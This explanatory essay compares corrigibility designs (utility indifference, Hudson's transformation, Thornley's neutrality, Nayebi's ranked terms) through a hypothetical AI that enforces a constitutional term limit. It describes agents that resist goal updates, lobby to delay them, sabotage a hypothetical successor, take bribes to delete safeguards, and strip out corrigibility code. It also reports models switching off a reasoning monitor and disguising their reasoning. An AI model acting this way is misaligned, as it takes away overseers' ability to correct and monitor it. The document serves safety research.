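Armstrong and O'Rourke's compensation subtracts what the agent itself expects to earn after the change, while Holtman's subtracts what an agent with the new goal could earn from the same position. For the republic, Holtman would subtract the score of an unaltered enforcer of the amended rule, even if the real enforcer had deleted its switching routine.

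| Enforcer's code | U1 it will earn | Score given A, subtracting its own forecast | Score given A, subtracting an unaltered enforcer's U1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 60 | 60 + 100 − 60 = 100 | 60 + 100 − 60 = 100 |
| Routine deleted | 0 | 0 + 100.5 − 0 = 100.5 | 0 + 100.5 − 60 = 40.5 |

With a 0.4 chance of ratification, deleting the routine under Holtman's formula would be worth 0.6 × 100.5 + 0.4 × 40.5 = 76.5 points, while keeping it is worth 100. Holtman proves the general case. The bonus and the deduction are the same whether or not the agent alters its shutdown goal, but an altered successor earns less on the original goal. The agent therefore prefers to leave the goal alone, as long as there is some chance that people will press the button.

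The incentive applies only to changes that would alter the agent's behaviour. In one simulation, Holtman's agent could change how many points its post-press goal gave for a petrol car. Electric cars earned 1 point and petrol cars −2. The agent was indifferent to raising the petrol value to 0.5, since it would still build electric cars, but it refused to raise the value to 1 or more. The republic's enforcer would likewise be indifferent to rewriting U1 in a form that led to the same decisions about every candidate.

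Holtman's formula therefore avoids the conflict between earlier and later versions and does not compensate the enforcer for damage to the goal. It still compensates the enforcer for damage to everything else. If the enforcer hard-wires its monitors or leaves its clerks untrained, an unaltered enforcer in the same position would also score lower, so the deduction falls too and offsets the loss.

### What the proof assumes

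Holtman's main proof that the agent is corrigible rests on three assumptions about the agent and its world:

1. One of the agent's best available actions always leaves its reward function intact.
2. The reward functions give the same scores whichever of them the agent is running.
3. The rest of the world responds in the same way whichever of them the agent is running.

Holtman couldn't complete the proof without the third assumption, and this led him to discover what happens when it is missing. The agent can build a device that detects an agent running only the shutdown goal and sabotages its work. The real agent runs the full function, so the device never harms it. But the compensation subtracts the score that an agent with only the shutdown goal could get. The device would lower that hypothetical agent's score, so less is subtracted and the real agent's score rises. Holtman calls this virtual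 self-sabotage.

The republic's enforcer could build a device that locks the ballot database against any program running U1 alone. If the device cut the deduction from 60 to 20, ratification would be worth 60 + 100 − 20 = 140 points, and the enforcer would promote the amendment. In simulation, Holtman's agent built a similar device and then lobbied for an earlier button press.

Holtman solves this by changing the agent in the imagined future so that it contains the full reward function, like the real agent, but acts only on the shutdown part. A detector therefore cannot tell the two agents apart. The improved version needs only a form of the first assumption.

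That assumption fails if something in the world can overpower the agent or outweigh its incentive to protect its function. Holtman imagines an unstoppable weasel that chews through the wiring of the agent's processor and scrambles its goal. No design would be corrigible in that world. Bribery is a more realistic threat. After the factory agent accepted six free cars to delete its compensation, it lobbied to delay the button press. In some runs, it predicted that it would accept and started lobbying before the offer arrived, to leave its successor in a good position.

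Before the vote, a bribe worth more than 5 points is enough to make the republic's enforcer delete its compensation term. Suppose a politician who opposes the amendment offers the enforcer access to a tax database that would raise expected U0 by 6 points if it deletes the term. Its successor would obstruct the vote, for a score of 95 + 6 = 101. Refusing scores 100, so the enforcer accepts, without anyone deceiving it or breaking into its code. Holtman suggests that a designer could reward an agent for raising an alarm when it expects its successor to lose the present reward function, which would at least warn the citizens about such a deal.

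The proof also covers only the reward function. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that an agent can make itself harder to correct by changing how it learns, because edits that improve its present performance may remove its ability to represent a later correction, give it weight or generalize from it. The republic's enforcer might save computing time by recording only whether a politician has served fewer than two terms. After ratification, U1 would be intact, but the enforcer couldn't tell a candidate for a third term from a candidate for a fourth. Holtman thinks his method could extend to more of an agent's machinery, but the enforcer's goal doesn't cover its records, so the compensation would make up for any utility it lost through this damage.

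Holtman has shown that a self-modifying agent can have a reason to keep an indifferent goal, though the strength of that reason depends on the situation. This is an advance on the pessimistic argument. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) instead constructs goals that it reports remove incentives for deliberate self-modification.

### Compensation for a series of amendments

When citizens amend their constitution more than once, the compensations accumulate according to a formula in Armstrong's 2015 paper. Let u be the agent's current utility function, v the new one, and K the sum of all its past compensations. The agent maximizes u + K before the change, and afterwards it maximizes

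v − E(v | the change happens) + E(u | the change is blocked) + K

Suppose the citizens have ratified the three-term rule, so K is 40. The rule turns out to be easier to police than the enforcer expected and is now worth 70 points, which brings the enforcer's total to 110. A new campaign proposes to abolish the term limit. If it succeeds, the enforcer will have little to police, and it expects 90 points from U2, the function that scores the new rule. The compensation for abolition is 70 − 90 = −20.

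| Constants added to U2 | Abolition fails | Abolition passes | Enforcer's incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 only | 110 | 130 | Promote abolition |
| −20 only | 110 | 70 | Obstruct abolition |
| 40 and −20 | 110 | 110 | Neither |

The enforcer needs a new compensation and must also keep the old one. If the program discarded the 40 points at the next amendment, the enforcer would resist every later change to keep them.

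The three-step model in Soares and colleagues covers only one change. An enforcer built to that model maximizes U1 after ratification, and U1 contains no compensation for abolition. Under U1, leaving the abolition vote alone scores 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 90 = 78 points and promoting abolition scores 0.3 × 65 + 0.7 × 85 = 79, so the enforcer would give up almost a point to stop the designers from adding the missing compensation. The designers have to add it before the three-term rule takes effect, and the enforcer has no reason to remind them.

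The legislature could write a compensation into every amendment, but a single omission would leave the enforcer with a stake in the next vote. Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, has the agent's program supply it automatically. A permanent "container" reward function refers to a replaceable "payload" function, which authorized people can upload through an input terminal. Whenever they replace payload p with payload i, the container adds

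V*(p) − V*(i)

The compensation is the value of continuing with the old payload minus the value of continuing with the new one, both from the agent's current position. In the republic, the payloads would be U0, U1 and U2, and the container would calculate a new compensation at each ratification. The agent adds up its rewards over its lifetime, so earlier compensations stay in the total.

Holtman tested the container in another version of the car factory. Without the compensation, the agent lobbied to delay the update whenever lobbying had any effect, but with the compensation it never lobbied, however effective lobbying was. Holtman adds that if the people later changed their minds and uploaded the original payload again, the agent would not interfere, even if returning to petrol cars was a mistake.

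### Compensation based on disobedience

The container did not always prevent lobbying in a second simulation, in which people could respond to a disobedient agent. If the agent kept building petrol cars after the update, they would conclude that it was faulty and disable its petrol-car equipment. The container calculates V*(p) for a hypothetical agent that ignores the update, so V*(p) includes the loss of that equipment. This made the compensation too small, and the real agent lobbied to delay the update.

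The agent lobbied only when lobbying was moderately effective, with each action delaying the update by 0.4 to 0.8 of a time step. When each action gained a full step or more, the imagined agent could delay the people's response enough to restore the compensation. Holtman finds it encouraging that the safety layer worked better for the most powerful agents, but says it's unclear whether designers can ever remove the remaining incentive completely.

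The republic would have the same problem. If the enforcer ignored a ratified amendment, the citizens would probably take away its power over the ballot. If this cut the value of continuing with the two-term rule from 100 points to 70, ratification would be worth 70 after compensation. Leaving the vote alone would then be worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 70 = 88, and obstructing it would be worth 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 65 = 92, so the enforcer would obstruct.

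Armstrong's device for randomly blocking the notice of ratification can lead to the same error, because an enforcer that misses the notice also keeps refusing candidates whom the citizens have decided to allow. Armstrong acknowledges in a footnote that a blocked change may differ from a goal that never changes in social situations. The compensation should instead be based on a future in which the citizens really rejected the amendment. This is harder to calculate, since the enforcer has to imagine different votes as well as a different program.

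### Amendments that change the container

A container settles who supplies later compensations, but citizens may find this part of the enforcer hard to amend. Holtman's agent is driven to preserve the container and leaves the payload open to change. If the republic later wanted court rulings to count as amendments, it might have to alter the container, and the enforcer could resist. Armstrong's agent is likewise indifferent only to changes made in the way its program prescribes. He considers this an advantage, since the agent should resist illegitimate changes to its values.

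The designers could add a procedure for replacing the container, with its own compensation, but the rule governing that procedure would then be the permanent part. It is probably better to put as little as possible in the container. It could hold the method of compensation and a reference to the current amendment procedure, with the details of that procedure kept in the register. Citizens could then change who votes, who certifies the result and which court settles disputes without altering the container.

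The enforcer must also remain able to apply rules nobody has proposed yet. Holtman suggests listing many possible payloads and penalizing the agent if it loses the ability to serve any one of them. The republic's list might include a one-term limit, a limit on consecutive terms only, and no limit at all. These penalties belong in the payload, so people can adjust them at each update, but whoever drafts an amendment must remember to include them.

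An amendment can also do harm by changing how the enforcer responds to later amendments. Holtman's 2019 paper describes this danger in agents that learn their goals from human feedback. Such an agent has an incentive to manipulate people into approving amendments that remove obstacles to a higher score. The risk is greatest if an amendment can reduce the agent's willingness to accept further ones. Holtman proposes his indifference layer as an emergency stop for these agents.

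The layer removes the enforcer's incentive to seek a harmful amendment in order to get an easier goal, but people can still adopt one. Suppose a president's supporters abolish the term limit and write U2 so that the enforcer loses points whenever citizens campaign to restore it. The container would install U2 like any other payload, and the enforcer would start suppressing those campaigns. The republic therefore needs a court or commission to examine each new utility function before anyone uploads it, and to reject any that rewards the enforcer for controlling later amendments.

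## Later designs that accept changes of goal

A court can examine a new utility function only if the enforcer has one that people can read. Developers train today's AI models on examples and rewards, and the finished model contains no written statement of its goal. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) criticizes Armstrong's and Holtman's designs for specifying a utility function without a method for instilling it. Thornley instead proposes a pattern of preferences that developers can train directly. Rubi Hudson, a researcher at the University of Toronto, proposes a goal that accepts updates and can also be trained directly, and Nayebi splits the goal into ranked terms. All three write about shutdown or goal updates in general, so the claims below about the republic are inferred from their results.

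### An enforcer that could refuse

Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation*, in its August 2026 version, turns almost any goal into one that leads an agent to accept updates. The agent is first allowed to refuse any update without penalty, so it has no reason to stop people from proposing one. Hudson then changes the goal so that the agent scores every action as if it were going to refuse updates, and adds a small bonus for accepting them.

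Let Q(s, a, refuse) be the total that the agent expects under its original goal if, in situation s, it takes action a, refuses any update that arrives, and goes on pursuing the original goal. The new reward is

R(s, a, refuse) = Q(s, a, refuse)

R(s, a, accept) = Q(s, a, refuse) + δ

where δ is a small positive number. The agent maximizes only the reward for its next action and ignores all later rewards. It can still plan ahead, because Q already includes the long-term results of each action. But it no longer has a motive to preserve its goal for the sake of rewards it would collect later.

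For the republic, let the original goal be U0. Suppose a future in which the enforcer applies the three-term rule is worth 40 points of U0, and δ is 2.

| Action | Response to an amendment | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the vote alone | Refuse | 100 | 100 |
| Leave the vote alone | Accept | 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 40 = 76 | 102 |
| Obstruct | Refuse | 95 | 95 |
| Obstruct | Accept | 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 35 = 89 | 97 |

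The enforcer leaves the vote alone with either goal, but the transformed goal also makes it obey the result, which it would otherwise ignore. It receives the bonus for being willing to accept an amendment, whether or not one arrives, so it gains nothing by promoting one.

Hudson proves that this goal is corrigible in the sense that a guarantee that the agent would keep its goal through every authorized update would never change which actions were best. He also proves that, until the first update request, the transformed agent performs as well on the original goal as an untransformed agent would. This second proof assumes that the world responds to the agent's actions and not to its goal.

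The amendment supplies the amended goal, U1, so the designers don't need to write it in advance or decide how it compares with U0. They do need to transform U1 before they install it, because an enforcer running plain U1 would refuse the next amendment.

Scoring actions as if the enforcer would refuse also avoids some of the problems with compensation. The calculation doesn't average over futures with or without ratification, so every action has a defined value even when ratification is certain or impossible. And arranging for an amendment to pass if and only if the president stays in office unlawfully leaves the enforcer's score unchanged at 50. When she stays, the enforcer is scored as if it refused the amendment that legalizes her stay, so U0 is still zero.

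The transformed agent is still just as unprepared for amendments, though. Hudson proves that it acts in the way that would be best for the original goal if authorized updates never took effect. The republic's enforcer would therefore leave its clerks untrained, and it would sign the ten-year contract for two-term checks because it plans as if it will run those checks for all ten years.

### What free refusal requires

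The transformation covers only updates that arrive through designated channels, which in the republic would mean the amendment procedure. If hackers try to rewrite the enforcer's goal by another route, the pretence of refusal doesn't apply, so the enforcer expects to lose U0 and has a reason to resist them. This suits a constitution, but it makes the choice of channel very important. For example, the enforcer would have accepted the Equal Rights Amendment if a president's declaration were enough, but not if the channel required the Archivist's certificate. Hudson warns that people could use a channel to replace a broadly beneficial goal with one that serves private interests, and suggests regulation or oversight bodies to control who may send updates.

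The enforcer must also be able to refuse an amendment without being penalized in practice. If citizens would take away its power over the ballot for ignoring a ratified amendment, the transformed enforcer could gain by obstructing the vote, just as it could with Holtman's container. It would still meet Hudson's definition of corrigibility, because a guarantee that it would keep its goal would not change whether it obstructs the vote.

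The designers could make the enforcer calculate Q as though citizens would tolerate a refusal, but the calculation would then rely on a forecast of public behaviour that is false according to the enforcer's own information. Or the constitution could give the enforcer a genuine right to ignore amendments, though it would be strange to grant a machine that power while hoping it never used it.

Hudson adds in a footnote that the transformation doesn't discourage interference that doesn't lower the agent's utility, and recommends making disruption of the update channel lower it at least slightly. Disrupting the amendment procedure instead raises the enforcer's utility, because neglecting the registry saves a point. The transformed enforcer scores neglect at 102 and maintenance at 101, so it lets the registry decay. It also limits public meetings to fifty people, since this raises expected U0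 by 2 points. Hudson acknowledges that an agent may prevent shutdown as a side effect of other work and leaves the problem to research on cautious agents.

### Monitors and self-modification

An extended version of the transformation covers sub-agents, the systems that an agent builds. It lets the agent refuse updates on their behalf as well as its own, so the agent loses nothing by building systems that accept updates. It also lists the actions that would create agents that do not accept updates, or agents that would build such agents, and subtracts a penalty from the original goal for taking any of them. The penalty is larger than the difference in value between the agent's best and worst actions, so no advantage can outweigh it. If the republic's enforcer has options worth between 0 and 101 points, a penalty of 102 lowers the value of building hard-wired monitors from 101 points to −1,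 and the enforcer builds the amendable ones.

Hudson proves that this works when the list is complete, but does not try to define which actions create an agent. He suggests that, for now, the list could cover training a neural network on a goal that doesn't accept updates. Such a list would miss both the republic's hard-wired monitors, which are ordinary programs, and the ballot database whose field for previous terms accepts only zero or one.

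Hudson also shows that the agent has no incentive to tamper with its own goal, even if faulty training has led it to value the reward signal itself. Such an agent might otherwise rewrite its goal to one that is easier to satisfy. Hudson's agent receives its reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so any rewriting comes too late to affect that reward, and the agent ignores later rewards.

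This removes one motive for self-modification without giving the enforcer a reason to keep its transformed goal. The enforcer calculates Q as if it were pursuing U0 with a right to refuse, whichever version of the goal it is running. Deleting the code that makes it accept amendments therefore leaves Q unchanged. The enforcer would make the deletion to save half a point of computing time, and it would also accept the politician's offer of a tax database worth 6 points. This is inferred from the formula; Hudson does not report it. It suggests that Holtman's version of compensation protects better against self-modification, since it gives the enforcer at least some reason to turn down small offers.

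### Tests of the transformation

Hudson tested the transformation on small neural networks in gridworlds, simulated rooms made of square tiles. In one experiment, the agent had to cross two tiles to reach its target. Each tile triggered a shutdown 90 per cent of the time unless the agent had first pressed a button to disable it, and only one tile was a designated channel. The agent was meant to disable the other tile and accept a shutdown from the designated one. With both tiles active, the transformed agent accepted a designated shutdown in 89 per cent of 64 training runs, about as often as possible. No other version did so in more than 10 per cent.

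The most useful comparison for a constitution is an agent that Hudson hard-coded to accept every designated request. In 62.5 per cent of runs, it learned to press the button that disabled the designated tile, rising to 80 per cent when that tile was the only active one. A republic that made it impossible for its enforcer to disobey a ratified amendment, but left the enforcer's goal unchanged, could similarly expect the enforcer to concentrate on stopping ratification.

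In a second experiment, the agent collected fruit, and picking certain unripe fruit under supervision triggered an update that would make it pick only ripe fruit. The transformed agent accepted an update in 95 to 98 per cent of test environments, depending on how much fruit there was, compared with about 5 per cent for a standard agent. The agent that couldn't refuse updates avoided supervision. Where fruit was most plentiful, it picked an average of 0.33 supervised fruits, while the standard agent picked 7.82. A large reward for accepting updates worked nearly as well as the transformation in that environment, but the acceptance rate fell to 74 per cent where fruit was scarce.

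Hudson then stated the transformed goal in a prompt. This seems to be the closest anyone has come to telling an AI system to be indifferent. Three language models worked on coding problems that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. A monitor read their reasoning and would shut them down if it caught them exploiting the tests. When the models learned that they could switch the monitor off, they did so 73 per cent of the time. When Hudson told them to work as though they were going to switch it off, but to leave it on, they switched it off 1 per cent of the time. Attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17 per cent to 0.1 per cent. They still exploited the tests about as often as before, as Hudson intended, because the transformation leaves the original goal in place.

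| Model | Monitor switched off, original goal | Monitor switched off, transformed goal | Reasoning disguised, original goal | Reasoning disguised, transformed goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 87.5% | 3.1% | 46.6% | 0.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5-Turbo | 100.0% | 0.0% | 3.6% → 1.7% with the option to switch it off | 0.0% |

These results are weaker evidence than those from the gridworlds. The new prompt included an instruction not to switch off the monitor, and the models may simply have followed it, as other models did when researchers clearly told them to allow a shutdown. The new prompt also left out the original's instruction to avoid getting caught, which could explain why the models stopped disguising their reasoning. Almost all of the disguised reasoning had come from one model.

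A similar prompt for the republic's enforcer might read, "Plan as though you will ignore any amendment, but obey it if it passes." Designers could easily test this, but they would need to compare it with a plain order to obey amendments. Only a difference between the two would show that telling the enforcer to plan as though it will ignore amendments had any effect.

### Preferences that ignore how long the agent lasts

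Thornley proposes that agents have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, a condition he abbreviates to POST. A trajectory is a complete course of events up to the agent's shutdown, and its length is the time until then. Such an agent might prefer making five paperclips in an hour to making four, but would have no preference between either of these and making nine in two hours. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent without a preference between two options chooses randomly between them.

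Thornley argues that real actions only change how likely each length is. He assumes that competent agents do not give anything up to shift probability between outcomes they have no preference between. For example, someone who likes all the flavours on an ice-cream shop's wheel equally would not bribe the staff to influence the spin. It follows that the agent never gives anything up to make an early or a late shutdown more likely, a property Thornley calls neutrality. This is his reply to the objection that the agent would choose at random whether to resist shutdown.

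His example is an agent that wants paperclips and can allow or resist shutdown. If it allows shutdown, it makes one paperclip now and has a 10 per cent chance of surviving to make two more. If it resists, it makes none now but has a 90 per cent chance of making two later. An agent that maximized expected paperclips would resist, because resisting yields 1.8 on average and allowing yields 1.2. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each time at which shutdown could happen. If shutdown comes early, allowing it yields one paperclip and resisting yields none. If shutdown comes late, allowing it yields three and resisting yields two. Allowing is better in both cases, so the neutral agent allows shutdown.

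With further assumptions, Thornley derives a stronger condition that he calls Neutrality+. For each action, the agent takes a weighted sum of the expected utilities given each possible trajectory length. The designers fix the weights in training, and the agent ignores how the action changes the probabilities of those lengths. It behaves as you might if you were certain that you couldn't affect when you would die.

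### Adapting it to amendments

An amendment does not shorten the enforcer's operation. Futures with the two-term rule and the three-term rule can both last twenty years, so POST allows the enforcer to prefer one to the other. With the usual figures, it would score obstruction at 91 and leaving the vote alone at 84, so it would obstruct the vote.

The designers could treat ratification as a shutdown. Thornley defines shutdown as the receipt of a particular signal, which could be the notice of ratification. The old enforcer would switch off, and a new one built for the amended rule would take over. Hudson describes a goal update in much the same way. Carey and Everitt expect solving the shutdown problem to be key to corrections in general, since a system that has shut down is unlikely to resist them. Under this design, the enforcer would use no resources to delay or hasten its replacement.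 But the designers would have to make sure that it cared only about events before its own shutdown. If it also cared about who won later elections, it would prefer, among futures of equal length, the ones in which hard-wired monitors outlasted it.

A closer adaptation would replace length with legal history. The enforcer would have preferences between two futures in which the amendment passes, and between two in which it fails, but never between a future of one kind and a future of the other. Applying Neutrality+ to these preferences, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, gives the score

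0.6 × E[U0 | not-A; a] + 0.4 × E[U1 | A; a]

Unlike plain indifference, this score counts results under the amended rule even before the vote. The enforcer would keep its monitors amendable, since they score 84 and hard-wired ones score 60.6. It would also train its clerks, because the training adds 0.4 × 30 = 12 points and subtracts only 1 point from other work. Thornley counts such foresight as an advantage over Armstrong's and Holtman's agents, which make long-term investments even when they are almost certain to shut down before those produce any benefit.

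The enforcer would still neglect the registry, because maintenance takes a point from its score under either rule. The score is also the same as that of the agent with fixed weights that commits itself to pressing its button if an asteroid hits. If the republic's enforcer arranged for the amendment to pass only when the president stayed unlawfully, its score would rise from 54 to 84.

Thornley accepts that neutral agents manage the news in this way but expects it to cause little trouble. The agent must bind itself before the news arrives, because afterwards it would have no reason to spend resources on the resistance it had planned. Binding itself also takes resources, and the agent won't do it if it takes too many. This is less reassuring for the republic, because the enforcer already handles petitions and could easily program a rule for hurrying one through. The arrangement would remain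 worthwhile until the effort took 30 points from its other work.

Thornley also admits that neutral agents are reckless. In his example, an agent can earn a user $1 legally, with a 1 per cent chance of an early shutdown, or steal $2, with a 99 per cent chance of one. In both cases it earns another $100 if it isn't shut down early. The agent steals, because $2 is better than $1 if it is shut down early and $102 is better than $101 if it isn't. Thornley replies that people can shut down such an agent and retrain it to care about theft. A republic could correct its enforcer in the same way, but if every correction needed an amendment, each one might take a year.

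### Training results and lost performance

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained agents to follow Thornley's pattern. The agents collected coins in gridworlds that contained a button for delaying shutdown. Each agent played the same gridworld many times without remembering its earlier choices, and it earned

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

for each coin. Here c is the coin's value, m is the most the agent could collect in a trajectory of the length it chose, i is the number of the current round, a is how often it has already chosen that length, and k is the number of available lengths. The researchers set λ to 0.9. With two lengths, an agent that repeats its first choice in the second round has its reward multiplied by about 0.95, and one that switches has it multiplied by about 1.05. Since the agent can't remember what it chose, its best policy is to choose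 a length at random and then collect as much as it can. An earlier paper by Thornley and colleagues proved that this policy is optimal.

The researchers measured neutrality by how evenly an agent chose between lengths, and usefulness by the share of available coins it collected given the length it chose. Two kinds of reinforcement-learning agent scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality and 0.74 and 0.75 for usefulness in 200 gridworlds they had not seen in training. They were 11 and 18 per cent more useful than agents with an ordinary reward, possibly because random choice reduced overfitting. A language model scored 0.96 for neutrality and 1.0 for usefulness, although it only had to pick one of five described plans. Nobody appears to have trained an agent to be neutral between legal histories.

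Thorstad objects that this measure of usefulness misses a loss of performance. Suppose an agent has two moves, or five if it presses the button, and can reach more coins with five. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects them all. A neutral agent presses it half the time, yet still counts as perfectly useful because it does the best it can with however many moves it gets. Adding coins to the five-move route can make the loss arbitrarily large. Thorstad compares the agent to someone who reasons that they will be better off not paying tax whether or not they are jailed, but ignores that not paying makes jail more likely.

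Cullen and colleagues agree that the number of coins collected is closer to what people usually mean by usefulness. They reject it as a target because an agent that maximized it would always choose the longer trajectory, and would therefore be liable to resist shutdown. Thornley discusses a similar example, in which a shady character asks for $10 to protect your car while you are away. Paying makes a smashed windshield much less likely, but whether or not it is smashed, you will wish you hadn't paid. Thornley replies that you should pay because you prefer losing $10 and having an intact windshield to keeping the $10 and having a smashed one, whereas a neutral agent has no such preference between trajectories of different lengths.

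In the republic, citizens want the enforcer to give up much of the lost performance. It could gain points of U0 by obstructing a campaign, but voters have a right to take those points away. Thorstad's objection has more force when the enforcer's own conduct provokes an amendment. Suppose that searching politicians' phones would raise the score by 1 point under either rule, but public anger would increase the chance of ratification from 0.4 to 0.9. Overall expected enforcement would fall from 84 points to 0.1 × 101 + 0.9 × 61 = 65. Both the neutral enforcer and the indifferent one would still order the searches.

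Thorstad calls such losses a safety tax, and argues that people can judge whether the tax is worth accepting only when they know how strongly agents resist shutdown. There is not yet comparable evidence on how strongly agents resist amendments.

### Ranked utility terms

Nayebi first considers agents that maximize a single stream of reward. He proves that no single reward function satisfies all five of Soares and colleagues' conditions in every environment he studies. In these environments, shutting down yields zero reward from then on, the agent can rewire itself to receive a constant reward more than twice the normal maximum, and some catastrophic situations still give it positive reward.

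This seems to be better evidence against ordinary reward training than against utility indifference. Utility indifference compensates the agent for shutting down, so the reward after shutdown is no longer zero. An agent like Holtman's also gains nothing from the larger reward, because it uses its present function to score a future in which it has been rewired. Nayebi's more direct criticism is that utility indifference does not ensure honesty or make sub-agents inherit good behaviour. The enforcer's misleading guide to the term limit and its hard-wired monitors support this criticism.

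Nayebi's agent adds up five terms, weighted so that the safety terms always outweigh the ordinary task. For deference, it earns 1 point if it proposes an action and waits for a human to approve it, and loses 1 if it acts without approval or shuts itself down. For truthfulness, it earns 1 point if everything it says is true and loses 1 otherwise. For caution, it loses points if it changes how well various other goals could be achieved, compared with doing nothing.

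The republic's enforcer would therefore submit its extra checks to an official, who could reject them. It also would not publish a guide falsely implying that nobody could change the term limit. But an official who opposed the amendment could approve the checks. The enforcer would also need approval for every decision about a candidate, so it would be closer to an adviser than an enforcer.

The published version of the paper adds to the caution term a measure of whether the agent's own five terms and their weights stay the same. If the task term includes the text of the two-term rule, amending the rule changes that term. The agent loses points only for a change that its own action makes more or less likely, so a ratification that would have happened anyway does not count against it. For example, if the terms and weights have a 0.6 chance of staying the same when the agent does nothing, obstructing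 the vote might raise that chance to 0.9, and promoting the amendment might lower it to 0.3. Both differ from inaction by 0.3, so the measure discourages both.

It also discourages the enforcer from applying the result of the vote. If the new rule takes effect only when the enforcer loads it, loading it is certain to change the enforcer's values, so the enforcer prefers to leave the old rule in place. Officials would have to install the amendment themselves. The designers could instead keep the rule's text in the official register and have the task term refer to whatever rule is in force. They would then need a separate measure of the enforcer's effect on the vote, because an amendment would no longer count as a change to the enforcer's values.

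A strict ranking could also stop legitimate enforcement during a campaign. Nayebi requires the weight on caution to exceed 2B/|c| times the weight on the task, where B is the largest possible task score and c is the score for the mildest breach of caution. If B is 100 and c is −0.05, caution needs more than 4,000 times the weight of the task. The audits that would raise expected U0 by 3 points also reduce the chance of ratification from 0.4 to 0.3. Averaging this drop of 0.1 with one other measure that the audits don't affect gives a breach of 0.05, which takes away at least 200 points. The enforcer would therefore abandon the audits, however many violations they might uncover.

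Nayebi extends the guarantee to agents that act over many rounds and create sub-agents, provided each sub-agent inherits exactly the same values. Let γ be the value of a point in the next round relative to a point now. The proof requires the safety margin for caution to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the combined size of all five terms. That margin is smaller than the weight on caution. Caution has the lowest weight of the four safety terms, so together they weigh more than four times as much as caution alone. The condition can therefore hold only if γ is below 1/9, and an enforcer with so low a γ would hardly plan ahead. The design might still work for a more patient enforcer, but the proof doesn't cover that case.

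Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary agent, such as one altered by hackers, will ever violate the conditions. Inspectors can check only a limited number of steps at a time, so the republic would have to keep inspecting the enforcer for as long as it was in use.

### Comparing the designs

The remaining alternative is an enforcer that values the amendment procedure for its own sake. Suppose designers give the uncompensated enforcer 20 extra points whenever citizens can propose, debate and vote on amendments freely. Leaving the vote alone is then worth 104 points. If the extra checks on the campaign's paperwork count as a restriction on the procedure, obstruction doesn't earn the extra points and is still worth 91, so the enforcer leaves the vote alone. It also maintains the registry and permits public meetings. But the enforcer still has a stake in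 the result, so it will look for ways to influence the vote that the designers' definition of a free procedure omits. If one-sided reports have the same effect as the extra checks but don't count as a restriction, publishing them is worth 111 points.

In the table, "proved" means a source proves the corresponding result for shutdown or goal updates, under its own assumptions. "Inferred" means the entry rests on the reasoning about the republic. The incomplete-preferences column covers the version based on legal history.

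| Requirement | Plain indifference | Free refusal (Hudson) | Incomplete preferences (Thornley) | Ranked terms (Nayebi) | Valuing the procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforce the amended rule once ratified | Yes (proved) | Yes (proved) | Yes (inferred) | Only if officials install it (inferred) | Yes (inferred) |
| Do not prevent ratification | Partly (proved) | Yes, if refusal is free and interference is costly (proved) | Partly (inferred) | Yes, where caution measures the effect (inferred) | Only in ways the definition covers (inferred) |
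| Do not cause ratification | Partly (proved) | Yes, on the same conditions (proved) | Partly (inferred) | Yes, where caution measures the effect (inferred) | Only in ways the definition covers (inferred) |
| Build only amendable sub-agents | No (proved) | Yes, for listed actions (proved) | Depends on the weights (inferred) | Yes, if they inherit its values exactly (proved) | Depends on the scale of U1 (inferred) |
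| Otherwise enforce the original rule fully | Yes (proved) | Yes (proved) | Partly (inferred) | Only with approval (proved) | Partly (inferred) |
| Keep the procedure working | No (inferred) | No (inferred) | No (inferred) | Preserves it but does not repair it (proved) | Yes (inferred) |

Free refusal and valuing the procedure have different weaknesses, so it makes sense to combine them by adding a reward for specific upkeep tasks to U0 and then applying Hudson's extended transformation to the result. The enforcer would maintain the registry as long as the reward exceeded the 1 point that maintenance takes from its other work. It would also have no reason to resist a reform that replaced the registry with fifty local ones. If the reform arrived as an update to the enforcer's goal, the enforcer would score its plans as though it would keep maintaining the single registry.

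This enforcer would still delete the transformation to save half a point. Its designers could add a penalty for this deletion to the original goal, but Hudson's proofs would not cover the new goal, because they apply only to goals that place no value on which goal the agent has. Until somebody extends the proofs, people outside the enforcer would have to check that the transformation was still there.
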